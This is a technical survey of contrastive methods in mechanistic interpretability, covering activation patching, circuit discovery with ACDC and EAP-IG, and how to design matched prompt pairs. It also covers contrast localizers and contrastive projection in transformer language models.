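# Contrastive methods for isolating sub-circuits in language models

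## Circuits, ablation and the problem of tasks with several parts

Contrastive methods for isolating sub-circuits find which components of a language model serve which part of a task. They belong to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer the computations inside trained neural networks. Researchers in this field usually pick one narrow behaviour, such as completing a sentence with the right name, and search for a small set of components that accounts for it. But most behaviours have more than one part. For example, a model that answers a question in French has to handle both the question and the language. Contrastive methods compare two versions of a task, or two inputs, that differ in one part, and look for the components that matter to that part.

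### How a transformer becomes a graph

Almost all of this work concerns transformers, the standard design for language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector, passes the vectors through a stack of layers, and converts the final vector into a score, called a logit, for every token that could come next. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, gave the description of the stack that circuit research still uses. Every token position has a running vector, the residual stream. Each layer contains several attention heads and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) block. These read from the stream through a linear projection, compute something, and add the result back. The stream does no processing of its own, so at any depth it is just the sum of the original token vector and everything that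 earlier layers have added. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, write this for the last token as

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + m_\ell + \sum_j a_{\ell j}$$

where $h_\ell$ is the stream after layer $\ell$, $m_\ell$ is the MLP block's output and $a_{\ell j}$ is the output of attention head $j$.

Attention heads move information between token positions, while an MLP block works on each position separately. Textbooks usually describe an attention layer as stacking its heads' outputs and multiplying the stack by one large matrix. Elhage and colleagues point out that this is algebraically the same as multiplying each head's output by its own smaller matrix and adding the results. The heads of a layer therefore act independently and in parallel, so it makes sense to delete one and leave the others in place.

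Because of this sum, the input to a late layer contains a separate term for the output of every earlier head and MLP block, so one can draw a direct connection between any two of them, however many layers apart. The result is the computation graph. Its nodes are units, the parts of the model that a researcher can switch off or swap, which are usually heads and MLP blocks but sometimes single neurons or learned features. Its edges are the connections along which units pass information. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, count 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small, a 2019 model that is tiny by current standards and that circuit researchers often study. The count depends more on the number of layers and heads than on the number of parameters. Among the Pythia models that Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) examined in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, the one with 410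 million parameters has 80,581 edges, while the one with a billion has only 10,009.

A circuit is a small subgraph of the computation graph that largely reproduces the model's behaviour on a task. Some definitions ask for the smallest such subgraph, but Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) acknowledge in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that researchers typically test only whether the subgraph is sufficient. A sub-circuit is the part of a circuit said to serve one sub-task, meaning one part of the task.

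### Ablation and activation patching

Researchers test whether a unit matters by ablating it, which means removing its contribution and observing how the output changes. Because a unit always adds some vector to the residual stream, removing its contribution means replacing that vector with another. Zero ablation uses a vector of zeros, mean ablation uses the unit's average output over a dataset, and resample ablation uses the unit's output on a different input. The usual objection to zero ablation is that later units may never have received such a value in training, so the model can break even when the ablated unit did nothing relevant. Mean ablation is less disruptive, but the average may also be a value that no real input produces.

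Resampling is now the most common choice, but it isn't always the best one. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested their search method on two tiny transformers compiled from known programs, so the correct circuits were known in advance. The method recovered the circuits perfectly with zeros but did poorly on both models with resampled values. On ordinary language models, the evidence leans toward resampling. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, found that resampling led to better circuits than averages did. However, their test also used resampling to score the circuits, which gives it an advantage.

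Resample ablation is one direction of a more general technique, activation patching. The experimenter picks two prompts that differ in some respect, runs the model on the first and saves its activations (the values its units compute), then runs it on the second while overwriting one unit's activation with the saved value. Heimersheim and Nanda use the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model should complete with "Rome". Patching in activations from "The Louvre is in" shows which units process the landmark. Using an Italian version of the Colosseum prompt instead would pick out units that track the language. Patching misses units that respond only to what the two prompts share. For example, if one prompt asks which country Angela Merkel leads and the other asks the same about Joe Biden, patching will miss any unit that only represents that the answer is a country.

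In circuit studies, a task consists of clean inputs, corrupted inputs paired with them, and a metric. For subject–verb agreement, Hanna and colleagues pair "The keys on the cabinet" with "The key on the cabinet" and measure how much more probability the model gives to verbs that agree with the subject than to verbs that don't. Another common metric is the logit difference, which is the correct answer's logit minus the wrong answer's.

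Patching can run in either direction. Putting a corrupted activation into the clean run ("noising") tests whether the unit is necessary for the behaviour, while putting a clean activation into the corrupted run ("denoising") tests whether the unit is sufficient to restore the behaviour by itself. Suppose unit C produces the answer only when it receives signals from both A and B. Noising either A or B breaks the behaviour, but denoising A alone achieves nothing because B is still corrupted. If C needs only one of the two signals, noising A alone changes nothing because B still supplies its signal, while denoising A alone restores the answer.

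Real models contain both arrangements. Some have backup heads, which do little until another head is ablated and then take over part of its function. In one study that Heimersheim and Nanda cite, the backup compensated for about 70% of the lost effect. Ablating a single unit therefore tends to understate its importance. Tests of sufficiency can also mislead, because a late unit patched in from a clean run carries the results of everything upstream of it. It can restore the behaviour even if earlier units did most of the computation.

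Both directions can also apply to a single edge. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, describes path patching, in which the experimenter changes what one unit receives from another and leaves the first unit's other connections alone. This can separate a direct influence from one that passes through a third unit.

### Measuring a circuit

The standard test of a candidate circuit is to ablate everything outside it and compare the result with the intact model. The score is called faithfulness. In the form that Mueller and colleagues use,

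$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(\text{full}) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $m$ is the task metric, $C$ the circuit, "full" the whole model and $\varnothing$ the empty circuit, with every unit ablated. Say the whole model puts the correct answer 3 logits ahead of the wrong one. The empty circuit, running entirely on corrupted activations, puts it 2 logits behind, so $m(\varnothing) = -2$. If the circuit puts it 2 ahead, its faithfulness is (2 + 2) / (3 + 2) = 0.8.

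A score of 1 means the circuit matches the full model, and 0 means it does no better than an empty circuit, but scores can fall outside this range. A circuit that reached 3.5 logits in the example would score 1.1. Some heads push against the correct answer, so a circuit that leaves them out can outperform the full model. A circuit that misses half of the helpful units and all of the harmful ones may also score near 1 by accident. One remedy is to replace the task metric with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, which penalises any departure from the full model's predictions. However, *Beyond Patching* (2026) notes that KL divergence treats every shift in probability as equally bad and doesn't show which edges help the right answer.

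Researchers also compare circuits with each other, mostly using the Jaccard index, which is the number of edges (or units) that two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. If one circuit has 100 edges, another has 80, and they share 60, the index is 60 / 120 = 0.5.

Inferring from a high Jaccard index that two tasks use the same mechanism is risky, as Hanna and colleagues show by running circuits for one task on the inputs of another. The circuit for naming a word's category ("diamonds, and other" → "gems") and the circuit for naming a capital's country had a Jaccard index of 0.58 over their units. The category circuit reached a faithfulness of 0.61 on the country task, but the reverse test gave only 0.2. No symmetric measure of overlap could have predicted this difference. Very high or very low overlap is informative enough, but most interesting comparisons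 fall in the middle range, where one has to test each circuit on the other's task.

### Automated search

Researchers in early circuit studies did the patching by hand. ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery), the method of Conmy and colleagues, automates this by removing edges one at a time, starting from the full graph and working backwards from the output. At each unit, it replaces the signal on an incoming edge with its corrupted value and measures how much this increases the KL divergence between the model's original predictions and its current ones. If the increase is below a chosen threshold, ACDC removes the edge. Removed edges stay removed during later tests. On a task where GPT-2 small must complete a date range with a later year, ACDC kept 68 of roughly 32,000 edges, all of which researchers had previously found by hand. The procedure is slow because every edge needs its own run of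 the model. The result also depends heavily on the threshold. In the Pythia experiments of Bayat Makou and colleagues, moving it one step up or down changed the circuit's size by a factor of two or three.

EAP-IG (edge attribution patching with integrated gradients) scores all the edges at once. Plain EAP estimates the effect of patching an edge by multiplying the difference between its corrupted and clean activations by the gradient of the loss, which measures how fast the loss changes with the receiving unit's input. Estimating this for every edge in the graph takes two forward passes and one backward pass. The estimate fails where the gradient is near zero at the clean input even though a larger change would matter. In EAP-IG, Hanna and colleagues therefore average the gradient over several blends of the clean and corrupted inputs (five are enough in practice). The researcher then builds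 a circuit from the high-scoring edges.

EAP-IG performed best on average in the comparison by Mueller and colleagues. On a copying task, however, Bayat Makou and colleagues found that EAP-IG circuits in Pythia models above 160 million parameters recovered only 2–15% of the model's accuracy, compared with 79–99% for ACDC circuits of the same size. Part of the gap probably comes from how edges are selected. Taking the top-ranked edges one by one can leave a disconnected set, whereas Hanna and colleagues use a greedy search that gives more faithful circuits. A third family of methods trains a mask, a set of numbers between 0 and 1 that determine how much of each unit or edge to keep.

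### Two jobs in one circuit

Each of these methods returns one subgraph per task, which is a problem when the task has several parts. In a standard example from Todd and colleagues, the prompt lists ten words, each followed by its opposite, and ends with a new word whose opposite the model should supply. To succeed, the model has to infer from the examples that antonyms are wanted and produce the right one.

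There is decent evidence that these processes are partly separate. Todd and colleagues looked for heads that carry the identity of the demonstrated task. They ran GPT-J, which has 448 attention heads, on prompts with the example answers shuffled so that the model couldn't infer a rule, and patched in each head's average activation from intact prompts. They then chose the ten heads that did most to restore the correct answer, averaged over many tasks, and summed those heads' average outputs for a given task into a single vector. Adding that vector to a prompt with no examples raised average accuracy from 5.5% to 57.5% over six tasks, including antonyms. This worked much better in the early and middle layers than in the late ones, which suggests that the vector specifies the task and later layers carry it out.

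An ordinary circuit for the antonym task doesn't show this division. In *Causal Head Gating*, Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025) introduce a method that trains one gate per attention head. They point out that a minimal circuit must contain both the heads that infer the task and the heads that produce the antonym, and that their basic method cannot tell the two groups apart. ACDC and EAP-IG can't either. Ablating a head of either kind lowers the score of the correct antonym, so both kinds stay in the circuit. Shuffling the example answers doesn't cleanly separate them, because the heads that produce the antonym depend on the inferred rule and so may behave differently without it. The mixture gets worse with richer tasks. Nam and colleagues observe that, for a set of mathematics problems, one circuit has to support reading English, mathematical reasoning, working in steps and writing LaTeX.

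A high faithfulness score does not show whether a circuit combines mechanisms for different tasks. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, ran EAP-IG on an equal mixture of addition problems and puzzles about which object is in which box. In the open model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the resulting circuit scored 0.92 on the addition and 0.70 on the boxes. Circuits found on one task alone failed on the other, scoring −0.17 and 0.12, so the model was evidently doing two different things and the mixed circuit covered both. The examples in that experiment could be separated by task, but every antonym example needs both sub-tasks, so they can't be separated this way. Many studies avoid the issue by using prompts without worked examples because, as Mueller and colleagues remark, learning from examples is hard to disentangle from the task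 itself.

A second prompt that states the rule in words ("Given an input word, generate the word with opposite meaning") helps separate the two parts of the task. The model still has to produce the antonym, but it no longer has to infer the rule from ten examples. Units that matter only for the first prompt are then candidates for inferring the rule, and units that matter for both are candidates for producing the antonym.

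## Building the pair of task variants

In the antonym example, the prompt that states the rule in words is the comparison case for the prompt with ten examples. Contrastive methods detect only what differs between the two, so the choice of comparison case largely determines what they can find.

### Why this rather than that

The idea comes from the philosophy of explanation. Van Fraassen (1980), in *The Pragmatic Theory of Explanation*, treats an explanation as an answer to a why-question, with the context determining which alternatives the question is about. Lipton, in *Making a Difference*, points out that many such questions have the form "Why this rather than that?" and calls the "that" a foil. His example is a famine in India with two causes that answer different questions. A drought may explain why the famine happened this year rather than in another year, and the failure to build up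 food reserves may explain why it happened in India rather than in another country.

Lipton compares this with the method of difference, John Stuart Mill's account of the controlled experiment. If an effect occurs in one case but not in another, and the two cases share every possible cause except one, that one is a cause. Lipton admits that real cases seldom differ in only one way. Researchers who study language models have an advantage, since they can run the same network on any two inputs. But the inputs may still differ in more ways than intended, and any of these differences can affect the result of a contrastive method.

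*Contrastive Projection* (Tuomi, 2026) applies the idea directly to language models. It subtracts the residual stream on one prompt from the residual stream on another, then translates the difference into words from the model's vocabulary. Tuomi concludes that what a contrast brings out is "chosen, not discovered", which slightly overstates the case. The researcher chooses what to contrast, but which units differ between the prompts, if any, is still an empirical matter.

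### Four kinds of contrast

Most contrasts in circuit research change one of four things.

| What changes | First prompt | Second prompt | What the contrast can reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| The needed information | hot → cold, big → small, wet → dry, fast → | hot → dry, big → cold, wet → small, fast → | Units that infer the rule from examples |
| The operation | The Colosseum is in the city of | The Colosseum is in the country of | Units that select which fact to recall |
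| A value | John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to | John and Alice went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to | Units that represent the names |
| How the prompt conveys the operation | Japan → Tokyo, Chile → Santiago, Egypt → | Map a country to its capital city: Egypt → | Units specific to examples or to instructions |

Shuffling the example answers, as Todd and colleagues did, corrupts the information about the task without changing the prompt's length, layout or vocabulary, but it doesn't remove all of that information. On the six tasks they focus on, GPT-J still answered 39% of questions correctly after shuffling, compared with 5.5% when given no examples. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, the figures were 52% and 8%. This makes sense for some of the tasks, since a shuffled list of English–French pairs still shows that the answers are in French. Units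 that detect the language from the list do so on both prompts, so the contrast will tend to miss them.

The size of this leftover depends on the tasks. In *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) used about 50 tasks and found that Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model trained to follow instructions, scored 19% with shuffled answers and 11% with no examples. Part of the gap between this 19% and the earlier scores after shuffling may also come from Todd and colleagues counting only questions that the model could answer with intact examples.

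Another way to corrupt a prompt is to add random noise to the vectors of its key tokens. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared this with swapping the key tokens for similar ones, such as "The Eiffel Tower" for "The Colosseum". The two methods led to different conclusions about the same models. When GPT-2 XL recalled facts, noise gave a clear peak in the importance of MLP blocks around layer 16. With swapped tokens, the peak was two to five times lower and hardly stood out. When GPT-2 small completed the sentence about John and Mary, noise also made one head look harmful, although earlier work had found that it helps by detecting the repeated name. The noise had largely removed that head's usual attention pattern.

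Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise creates inputs unlike those the model normally processes. They call their evidence tentative but recommend swapping tokens instead. A swap amounts to a change of value, since the second prompt is an ordinary sentence with its own correct answer.

Even a change of value can be ambiguous. Heimersheim and Nanda list several foils for the prompt about John and Mary, where the right answer is "Mary". If the second sentence begins with "Mary gave" instead of "John gave", the answer becomes "John". This changes both the name and its position in the first sentence, from second to first. If the first sentence also begins with "Mary and John", the answer is still "John", but it now comes second, as "Mary" did, so only the name has changed. Units that respond to the first foil but not to the second probably track position. They advise using narrow changes like these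 to explore what each unit does, and a wide range of changes to confirm a whole circuit.

One can also use the same material to vary the operation and a value separately. Nam and colleagues, repeating an earlier study's design, used sequences such as "flow, Started, flow", which follows the pattern ABA, and "flow, Started, Started", which follows ABB. Some of their prompt pairs change the pattern, while others keep the pattern and swap the words. Changing the pattern should affect heads that carry the abstract rule, and swapping the words should affect heads that fetch the actual word.

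Conveying the operation differently is the loosest of the four contrasts. It keeps the required answer fixed but changes almost everything before it. Davidson and colleagues say their two prompts share only the final question.

### An audit of the antonym prompts

The central example in Nam and colleagues' paper is a contrast of this loose kind, although they describe their task variants as sharing "all features except for a controlled difference in the required operation". The demonstration prompt has ten antonym pairs in the form "Q: X, A: Y", followed by a new word. The instruction prompt replaces the ten pairs with a one-sentence description of the task and a single pair.

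The two prompts do share some important features. Both end with the new word in the same format, and the correct answer is the same. The model can also do well on both: for the task of turning singular nouns into plurals, it scored 98% on each variant before any intervention. The units that produce the answer therefore have much the same job in both cases. But the prompts differ in more than how the model works out the task. (The lengths below are estimates that count each word, punctuation mark and line break as one token.)

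| Feature | Demonstration prompt | Instruction prompt | Possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | About 85 tokens | About 25 tokens | Including units that only handle longer contexts |
| Uses of the "Q, A" format | Eleven | Two | Including units that detect repetition |
| Earlier answers | Ten | One | Including units that copy the form of previous answers |
| Worked examples | Ten | One | Missing units that can infer the rule from one example |
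| Description in English | None | One sentence | Including units that process sentences in general |

Repetition is probably the most serious problem. Suppose a head only detects that the same format has occurred many times and makes another short answer more likely. The model may rely on this head when given ten examples but hardly at all when given an instruction. A contrastive method would then include it in the sub-circuit for inferring the rule, even though the head carries no information about antonyms.

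Some evidence supports this possibility. The ten heads that Todd and colleagues identified as carrying the task mostly attend to the answers in the examples. This resembles the behaviour of induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and promote whatever came after it. Not all ten behave this way on other repetitive text, so repetition can't be the whole explanation, but it may be part of it. The correct antonym usually isn't among the earlier answers, so copying one of them would usually fail. Still, ten previous answers are better evidence than one that the next answer should be a single lower-case English word.

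The example left in the instruction prompt causes the opposite error. A head that can infer the rule from one example may help with both prompts, and the contrast will then leave it out. The example also makes it harder to interpret a mask that breaks the demonstration variant but not the instruction variant. The model might be following the instruction, but it might also be getting some help from the remaining example. In tests by Todd and colleagues, accuracy on many tasks levelled off after a few examples, so a single one may well be useful.

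Removing that example would make the contrast cleaner, but instructions alone may not work for every task. Davidson and colleagues used instructions with no examples and had to drop six classification tasks, including one on whether film reviews are positive or negative, because the instructions often didn't specify the form of the answer. This shouldn't be much of a problem for antonyms, where the answer is just a word.

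A less obvious problem is that the instructions resemble each other. Nam and colleagues took their descriptions from Todd and colleagues, whose six descriptions all begin with "Given" and tell the model to "generate" something. Nam and colleagues trained each mask on five tasks and tested it on the sixth, which guards against a mask that works only for one task, such as antonyms, but doesn't rule out one that interferes with how the model processes this shared wording. The demonstration prompts have the same weakness because they all use one layout. Varying the wording and layout would help, and Todd and colleagues had already tried 20 other layouts.

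Extra control prompts could separate some of these explanations. For example, adding ten shuffled word pairs to the instruction prompt would make it roughly match the demonstration prompt in length, repetition and number of earlier answers. If a head still matters only when the examples are intact, it is doing more than detecting repetition. However, this control introduces a new difference, because the shuffled pairs would contradict the instruction and might lower accuracy.

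### A neutral baseline for an instruction

Patching also needs a prompt that lacks the relevant information. Shuffled answers work for demonstrations, but instructions have no obvious equivalent. Rearranging the words of "Create an opposing term" would leave "opposing" in the prompt, and deleting the sentence would change the prompt's length. Davidson and colleagues therefore constructed three kinds of uninformative replacement, each roughly matching the real instruction in length and in the probability the model assigns to it.

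The researchers first showed a much larger model, Llama-3.1-405B, examples of each task and prompted it to write instructions. It wrote ten short instructions in each of twenty rounds, which gave about 200 per task before the researchers removed duplicates. They repeated the process for longer instructions.

- **Token sequences of equal probability.** The procedure builds a new sequence one token at a time. At each step it looks for tokens that are about as probable, given the new sequence so far, as the corresponding token was in the real instruction. Formally, a candidate $\tilde{w}_l$ must satisfy

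$$\left|\log P(\tilde{w}_l \mid \tilde{w}_{<l}) - \log P(w_l \mid w_{<l})\right| \leq \tau$$

  where $w_l$ is token number $l$ of the real instruction and $w_{<l}$ is everything before it. The tolerance $\tau$ starts at 0.1 and grows in steps of 0.1 until at least one token qualifies. The procedure then picks one of the qualifying tokens at random. The result is usually gibberish, such as "cabbage(path_info ===".
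- **Real text.** Davidson and colleagues collected about 65,000 openings of passages from Wikipedia. For each instruction, they took at least 100 openings of about the same length and chose those whose total probability was closest. One replacement for "Create an opposing term" was "The adult cattle egret".
- **Instructions for other tasks.** They applied the same selection procedure to the instructions written for the other tasks. Here, one replacement was "Provide the plural version".

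Gibberish and Wikipedia baselines contain no instruction, so a contrast with either can bring out units that detect the presence of an instruction. When the baseline is an instruction for another task, the contrast focuses on which task is requested. Davidson and colleagues also draw this distinction. They found that the most important heads didn't differ greatly between baselines, although those found with the other-task baseline differed somewhat from those found with the other two. Their main results average over all three.

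Averaging is reasonable for finding heads that matter to instructions in general. For isolating how the model infers one rule, the other-task baseline looks like the best choice, since both prompts require the model to recognise an instruction. But this baseline isn't really neutral, because it contrasts two operations. "Provide the plural version" pushes the model toward a plural, so a patched activation has to overcome that competing rule as well as supply the missing one.

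### Matching length, position and difficulty

Tuomi measured how much small mismatches can distort a comparison, mainly in Phi-2, a model with 2.7 billion parameters. One test compared "The hot dog was" with "The cold dog was", and the difference between their residual streams at layer 20 pointed toward words about food. Changing "The" to "the" in only one prompt moved the highest-ranked food word from rank 3 to rank 12 (counting from 0). The change distorted the comparison because it affected the first token, whose residual-stream vector at layer 8 was about twenty times as long as those of later tokens. Tuomi recommends putting the same few words before the intended difference in both prompts. Equal length also matters because it keeps corresponding tokens at the same position.

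The prompts should also have the same token at the position where the researcher compares them. In another test, one prompt was about reading a novel and the other about watching a lecture. When both ended in "dull", the difference between the topics was clear from the middle layers onward. When one ended in "boring" instead, the difference vector at layer 1 was up to ten times as long. The difference between the two near-synonyms obscured the difference between the topics, which became readable only near the end of the network.

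The contrast also depends on whether the model predicts the same next token for both variants. After "The capital of Japan" and "The currency of Japan", the model predicts "is", so comparing the residual streams at "Japan" reveals the relation, with words about places for one prompt and words about money for the other. At "is", the same comparison gives the names of cities and currencies. The token position can therefore determine whether a contrast shows how the model selects an operation or what answer it produces.

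The antonym prompts meet these standards only in part. They end in the same tokens and call for the same answer, which helps cancel out the units that produce that answer, but their lengths and openings are very different. Tuomi's measurements don't show how much this would affect an ablation experiment, since they concern the words readable from a difference vector. They also come from examples Tuomi selected as the most illustrative of several hundred.

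A closely matched pair can still differ in several ways, some of which may barely affect the output. Tuomi found that "hot dog" and "cold dog" differed in edibility, association with pets, and temperature. Moving the "cold dog" activations along the edibility direction at layer 20 gave food words only 3% of the combined probability of food and animal words. Moving them along the pet direction gave 1%, and changing both gave 98%. Temperature made almost no difference.

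One remedy is to average over several foils that share the intended difference but vary in other respects. Comparing "hot dog" with cold, angry, old, pet and stray dogs raised the highest-ranked food word at "dog" from rank 17 to rank 3 in Pythia-1.4B, but only from rank 60 to rank 20 in Qwen2.5-1.5B. For the antonym prompts, this would mean using several instructions and layouts.

Finally, the model should succeed on both variants, unless one is a prompt deliberately corrupted to lower performance. If the model already fails on one variant, a mask can satisfy the requirement to break it without removing anything relevant. Unequal difficulty can also mislead. Ablating almost any helpful unit may break a variant that the model barely manages, while an easier one can tolerate more damage. The harder variant will then seem to depend on more units, even if none of them is specific to it.

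How closely the two variants match in difficulty depends on the model. In tests by Davidson and colleagues, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which Nam and colleagues also used, averaged 79% with ten examples and 83% with the five best instructions for each task. The base version of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, which is not trained to follow instructions, averaged 74% with examples and 58% with instructions. Davidson and colleagues kept only prompts that the model answered correctly, and dropped a task if any of its five best instructions had fewer than 20 such prompts. This filtering makes the comparison fairer, but it restricts the conclusions to questions the model can already answer and instructions that already work well.

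## Measuring each variant separately and subtracting

The simplest way to use a pair of task variants is to measure every unit on each variant and subtract one result from the other. The measurement may be the unit's activation or whether the unit belongs to a circuit found on that variant alone. These methods are easy to run because neither measurement depends on the other. But they do not check whether the units left after the subtraction contribute to the sub-task that distinguishes the variants.

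### Differences in activation

Suppose a researcher has a positive set of prompts that require some sub-task and a negative set that don't. The mean activation difference of a unit $u$ is

$$d_u = \bar{a}_u^{P} - \bar{a}_u^{N}$$

where $\bar{a}_u^{P}$ and $\bar{a}_u^{N}$ are the unit's average activations on the positive and negative sets. Some units have much larger activations than others, so ranking by $d_u$ tends to favour those units. The usual remedy is to divide by the uncertainty of the difference, which gives the statistic of Welch's t-test:

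$$t_u = \frac{\bar{a}_u^{P} - \bar{a}_u^{N}}{\sqrt{s_P^2/n_P + s_N^2/n_N}}$$

Here $s_P^2$ and $s_N^2$ are the variances of the unit's activation within each set, and $n_P$ and $n_N$ are the numbers of prompts. With 100 prompts in each set, a unit that averages 2.0 on one set and 1.5 on the other, with a standard deviation of 0.5 on both, has a t-value of about 7. A unit that averages 10 and 8 with a standard deviation of 10 has a t-value of only 1.4, although the difference between its averages is four times as large.

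The researcher then keeps the units with the highest t-values, often the top 1%. This rule selects units even when all of them respond in the same way to both sets. Given 100,000 such units, a 1% cutoff would still select 1,000.

This procedure is called a contrast localizer when it is applied to language models. The name comes from brain imaging, where neuroscientists find the regions that handle an ability by comparing a person's brain activity on two closely matched tasks. In the language-model studies below that specify their units, each unit is a single coordinate of the residual stream after a given layer. These units are hard to interpret because ablating one removes a small part of every earlier layer's contribution.

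### Testing the contrast localizer

*Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues, 2025) tested the localizer on 11 language models and 5 models that also process images, with 3 to 90 billion parameters. The first of its two contrasts was meant to find units for theory of mind, the ability to reason about what others believe. It compared ten stories in which a character holds a false belief with ten in which a photograph shows an outdated scene. The second compared 100 hard arithmetic problems (numbers from 100 to 200) with 100 easy ones (numbers from 1 to 20). It was modelled on a contrast that neuroscientists use to find brain regions that are more active during difficult tasks.

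For each contrast, the researchers ablated the top 1% of units by setting them to zero, then measured the model's accuracy on related benchmarks. As controls, they ablated the 1% of units with the lowest t-values and, in 15 draws, a random 1%. Ablating the top units did not lower accuracy significantly more than ablating the controls. On MATH, a mathematics benchmark, ablating the lowest-ranked units lowered accuracy significantly more than ablating either the top units or random ones. The method also failed to separate the two abilities, since ablating the top arithmetic units lowered accuracy on all three theory-of-mind benchmarks more than ablating the top theory-of-mind units did.

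The way units are ranked may explain the surprising result on MATH. Under Jamaa and colleagues' formula, a unit with a very low t-value responds more strongly to the negative set than to the positive set, although they describe the lowest-ranked units as the least active. The lowest-ranked units for arithmetic could therefore be the ones most active on easy arithmetic, and it would be unsurprising if these mattered for mathematics. This wouldn't show that the localizer works, since its top units also failed to beat random ones.

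Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026), in *On Emergent Social World Models*, avoided this problem by choosing control units whose t-values were close to zero. They also used far more stimuli, 1,400 newly generated ones in four groups, and tested 20 models. Some of their contrasts used very closely matched prompts. In one, both prompts contain the same story about a player who rejects an unfair offer in a bargaining game, but one ends with a question about what the player believes and the other with a question about how much money he will have.

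Their results were only slightly better. Across all models and localizers, ablating the selected units lowered theory-of-mind performance by 0.25 on the scale of their regression. This was only 0.06 more than ablating the control units did, so roughly three quarters of the damage wasn't specific to the selected units. Three of the eight localizers accounted for most of the advantage over the controls. The bargaining contrast was one of them, but a contrast about moral intentions was not, even though it also used exactly matched pairs, so close matching evidently isn't enough.

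The researchers also tried a stricter selection rule. When a localizer has several kinds of positive and negative prompts, one can compute a t-value for every pairing and score the unit by the lowest:

$$m_u = \min_{j,k} \, t_u(P_j, N_k)$$

A unit then scores highly only if it responds more to every kind of positive prompt than to every kind of negative prompt. This should exclude units that react to a quirk of one set. In practice, ablating the units selected this way had about the same effect as ablating those selected by the ordinary test.

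The localizer seems to do better on grammar. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) reports that ablating the top 1% of units for a grammatical phenomenon reduced performance by 7.61% on average, compared with 1.68% for random units. But ablation didn't do the most harm on the phenomena for which the localizer selected the most consistent units. Finding the same units in a second sample of sentences shows that the difference in activation is real, but not that the model relies on it.

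Even a clear advantage over random units can be misleading. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) criticises an earlier study that used a localizer to identify a "language network" in language models. According to this critique, the localizer may simply have found outlier neurons, and setting these to zero could harm almost any ability. A random sample contains few such outliers, so it is too weak a control. A better control would use units whose activations are similar in size to those of the selected units.

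### Why a difference in activation may not matter

A unit affects the output through what later units do with its activation. For small changes, the effect on the task metric $m$ of moving a unit from its negative to its positive average is approximately

$$\Delta m \approx \frac{\partial m}{\partial a_u}\left(\bar{a}_u^{P} - \bar{a}_u^{N}\right)$$

The localizer estimates the term in brackets, the difference in activation, and ignores how much the metric changes per point of activation. If a unit's activation differs by 5 but each point changes the metric by 0.001, the effect is 0.005. If another unit's activation differs by 0.1 but each point changes the metric by 2, the effect is 0.2, or forty times as much. EAP, from the first section, includes both terms.

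Subtraction can also produce the opposite error. It gives a score of zero to any unit that is equally active on both variants, even if later units use its output on only one of them. In the antonym example, a unit that represents the new word "fast" could have the same activation whatever the task, though the model might use it to produce the antonym and not to, say, count the words in the prompt.

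*From Correlation to Cause* (2026) gives an example of units that differ sharply but matter only a little. It examines learned features in GPT-2 on sentences like the one about John and Mary. Each of the ten most selective features responds to one name when that name is the correct answer, with an activation gap of between 28 and 48. Ablating one of these features lowers the correct answer's lead by an average of 0.67 logits when the name it responds to is correct, and has almost no effect otherwise, so the features do have the role that the difference suggests. But ablating the top five together reduces the average lead over the whole test set only from 3.71 to 3.47 logits, and accuracy from 100% to 98.4%, so the model must have other ways to represent the name.

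Selectivity can also look stronger than it is. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, looked for single neurons that respond to a concept such as Paris. In a representative model, the best neurons separated the concept from other text by about six standard deviations on the sentences used to choose them, but by only about two on new sentences. Forcing one of these neurons to a high value degraded the text without making the model write about the concept. The model did write about the concept when they added a direction spread over many coordinates.

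The same study compared two rankings of language-specific neurons, one by activation difference and one by activation multiplied by its gradient. Ablating the top neurons harmed some languages more than others under both rankings, but the direction of the asymmetry reversed. Using only one ranking would have made the result look more robust than it was.

### Reading a difference as words

A t-test indicates which units differ but not what the difference represents. Contrastive projection, the method by Tuomi that the previous section used to illustrate matching, tries to answer the second question. It multiplies the difference between the two residual-stream vectors by the unembedding matrix $W_U$, which the model normally uses to turn its final vector into logits:

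$$\Delta \text{logits}_\ell = W_U\left(h_\ell^{\text{hot}} - h_\ell^{\text{cold}}\right)$$

Tokens that the first prompt favours relative to the second have the highest values, and tokens that the second favours have the lowest.

Phi-2 tends to continue "The hot dog was" with something about food and "The cold dog was" with something about an animal. Converting the middle-layer vector from either prompt to words gives little besides common words such as "not" and "more". These are likely continuations of both prompts, so they cancel when one vector is subtracted from the other. From layer 8 onward, one end of the difference gives food words such as "fried", "crispy" and "delicious". At the other end, animal words such as "grooming" and "Paw" become clear by about layer 20.

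Tuomi also applies the subtraction to the output of individual blocks and heads. At the word "dog", the difference in the layer-4 MLP block's output is about five times as large as the difference in attention output, and "fried" appears only in the MLP difference. In layer 5, one head at "was" attends strongly to "dog", with a weight of 0.91 for the hot dog and 0.74 for the cold one, and writes words such as "cooked" and "eaten". This suggests that the MLP block recognises the phrase and the head carries the result forward to "was".

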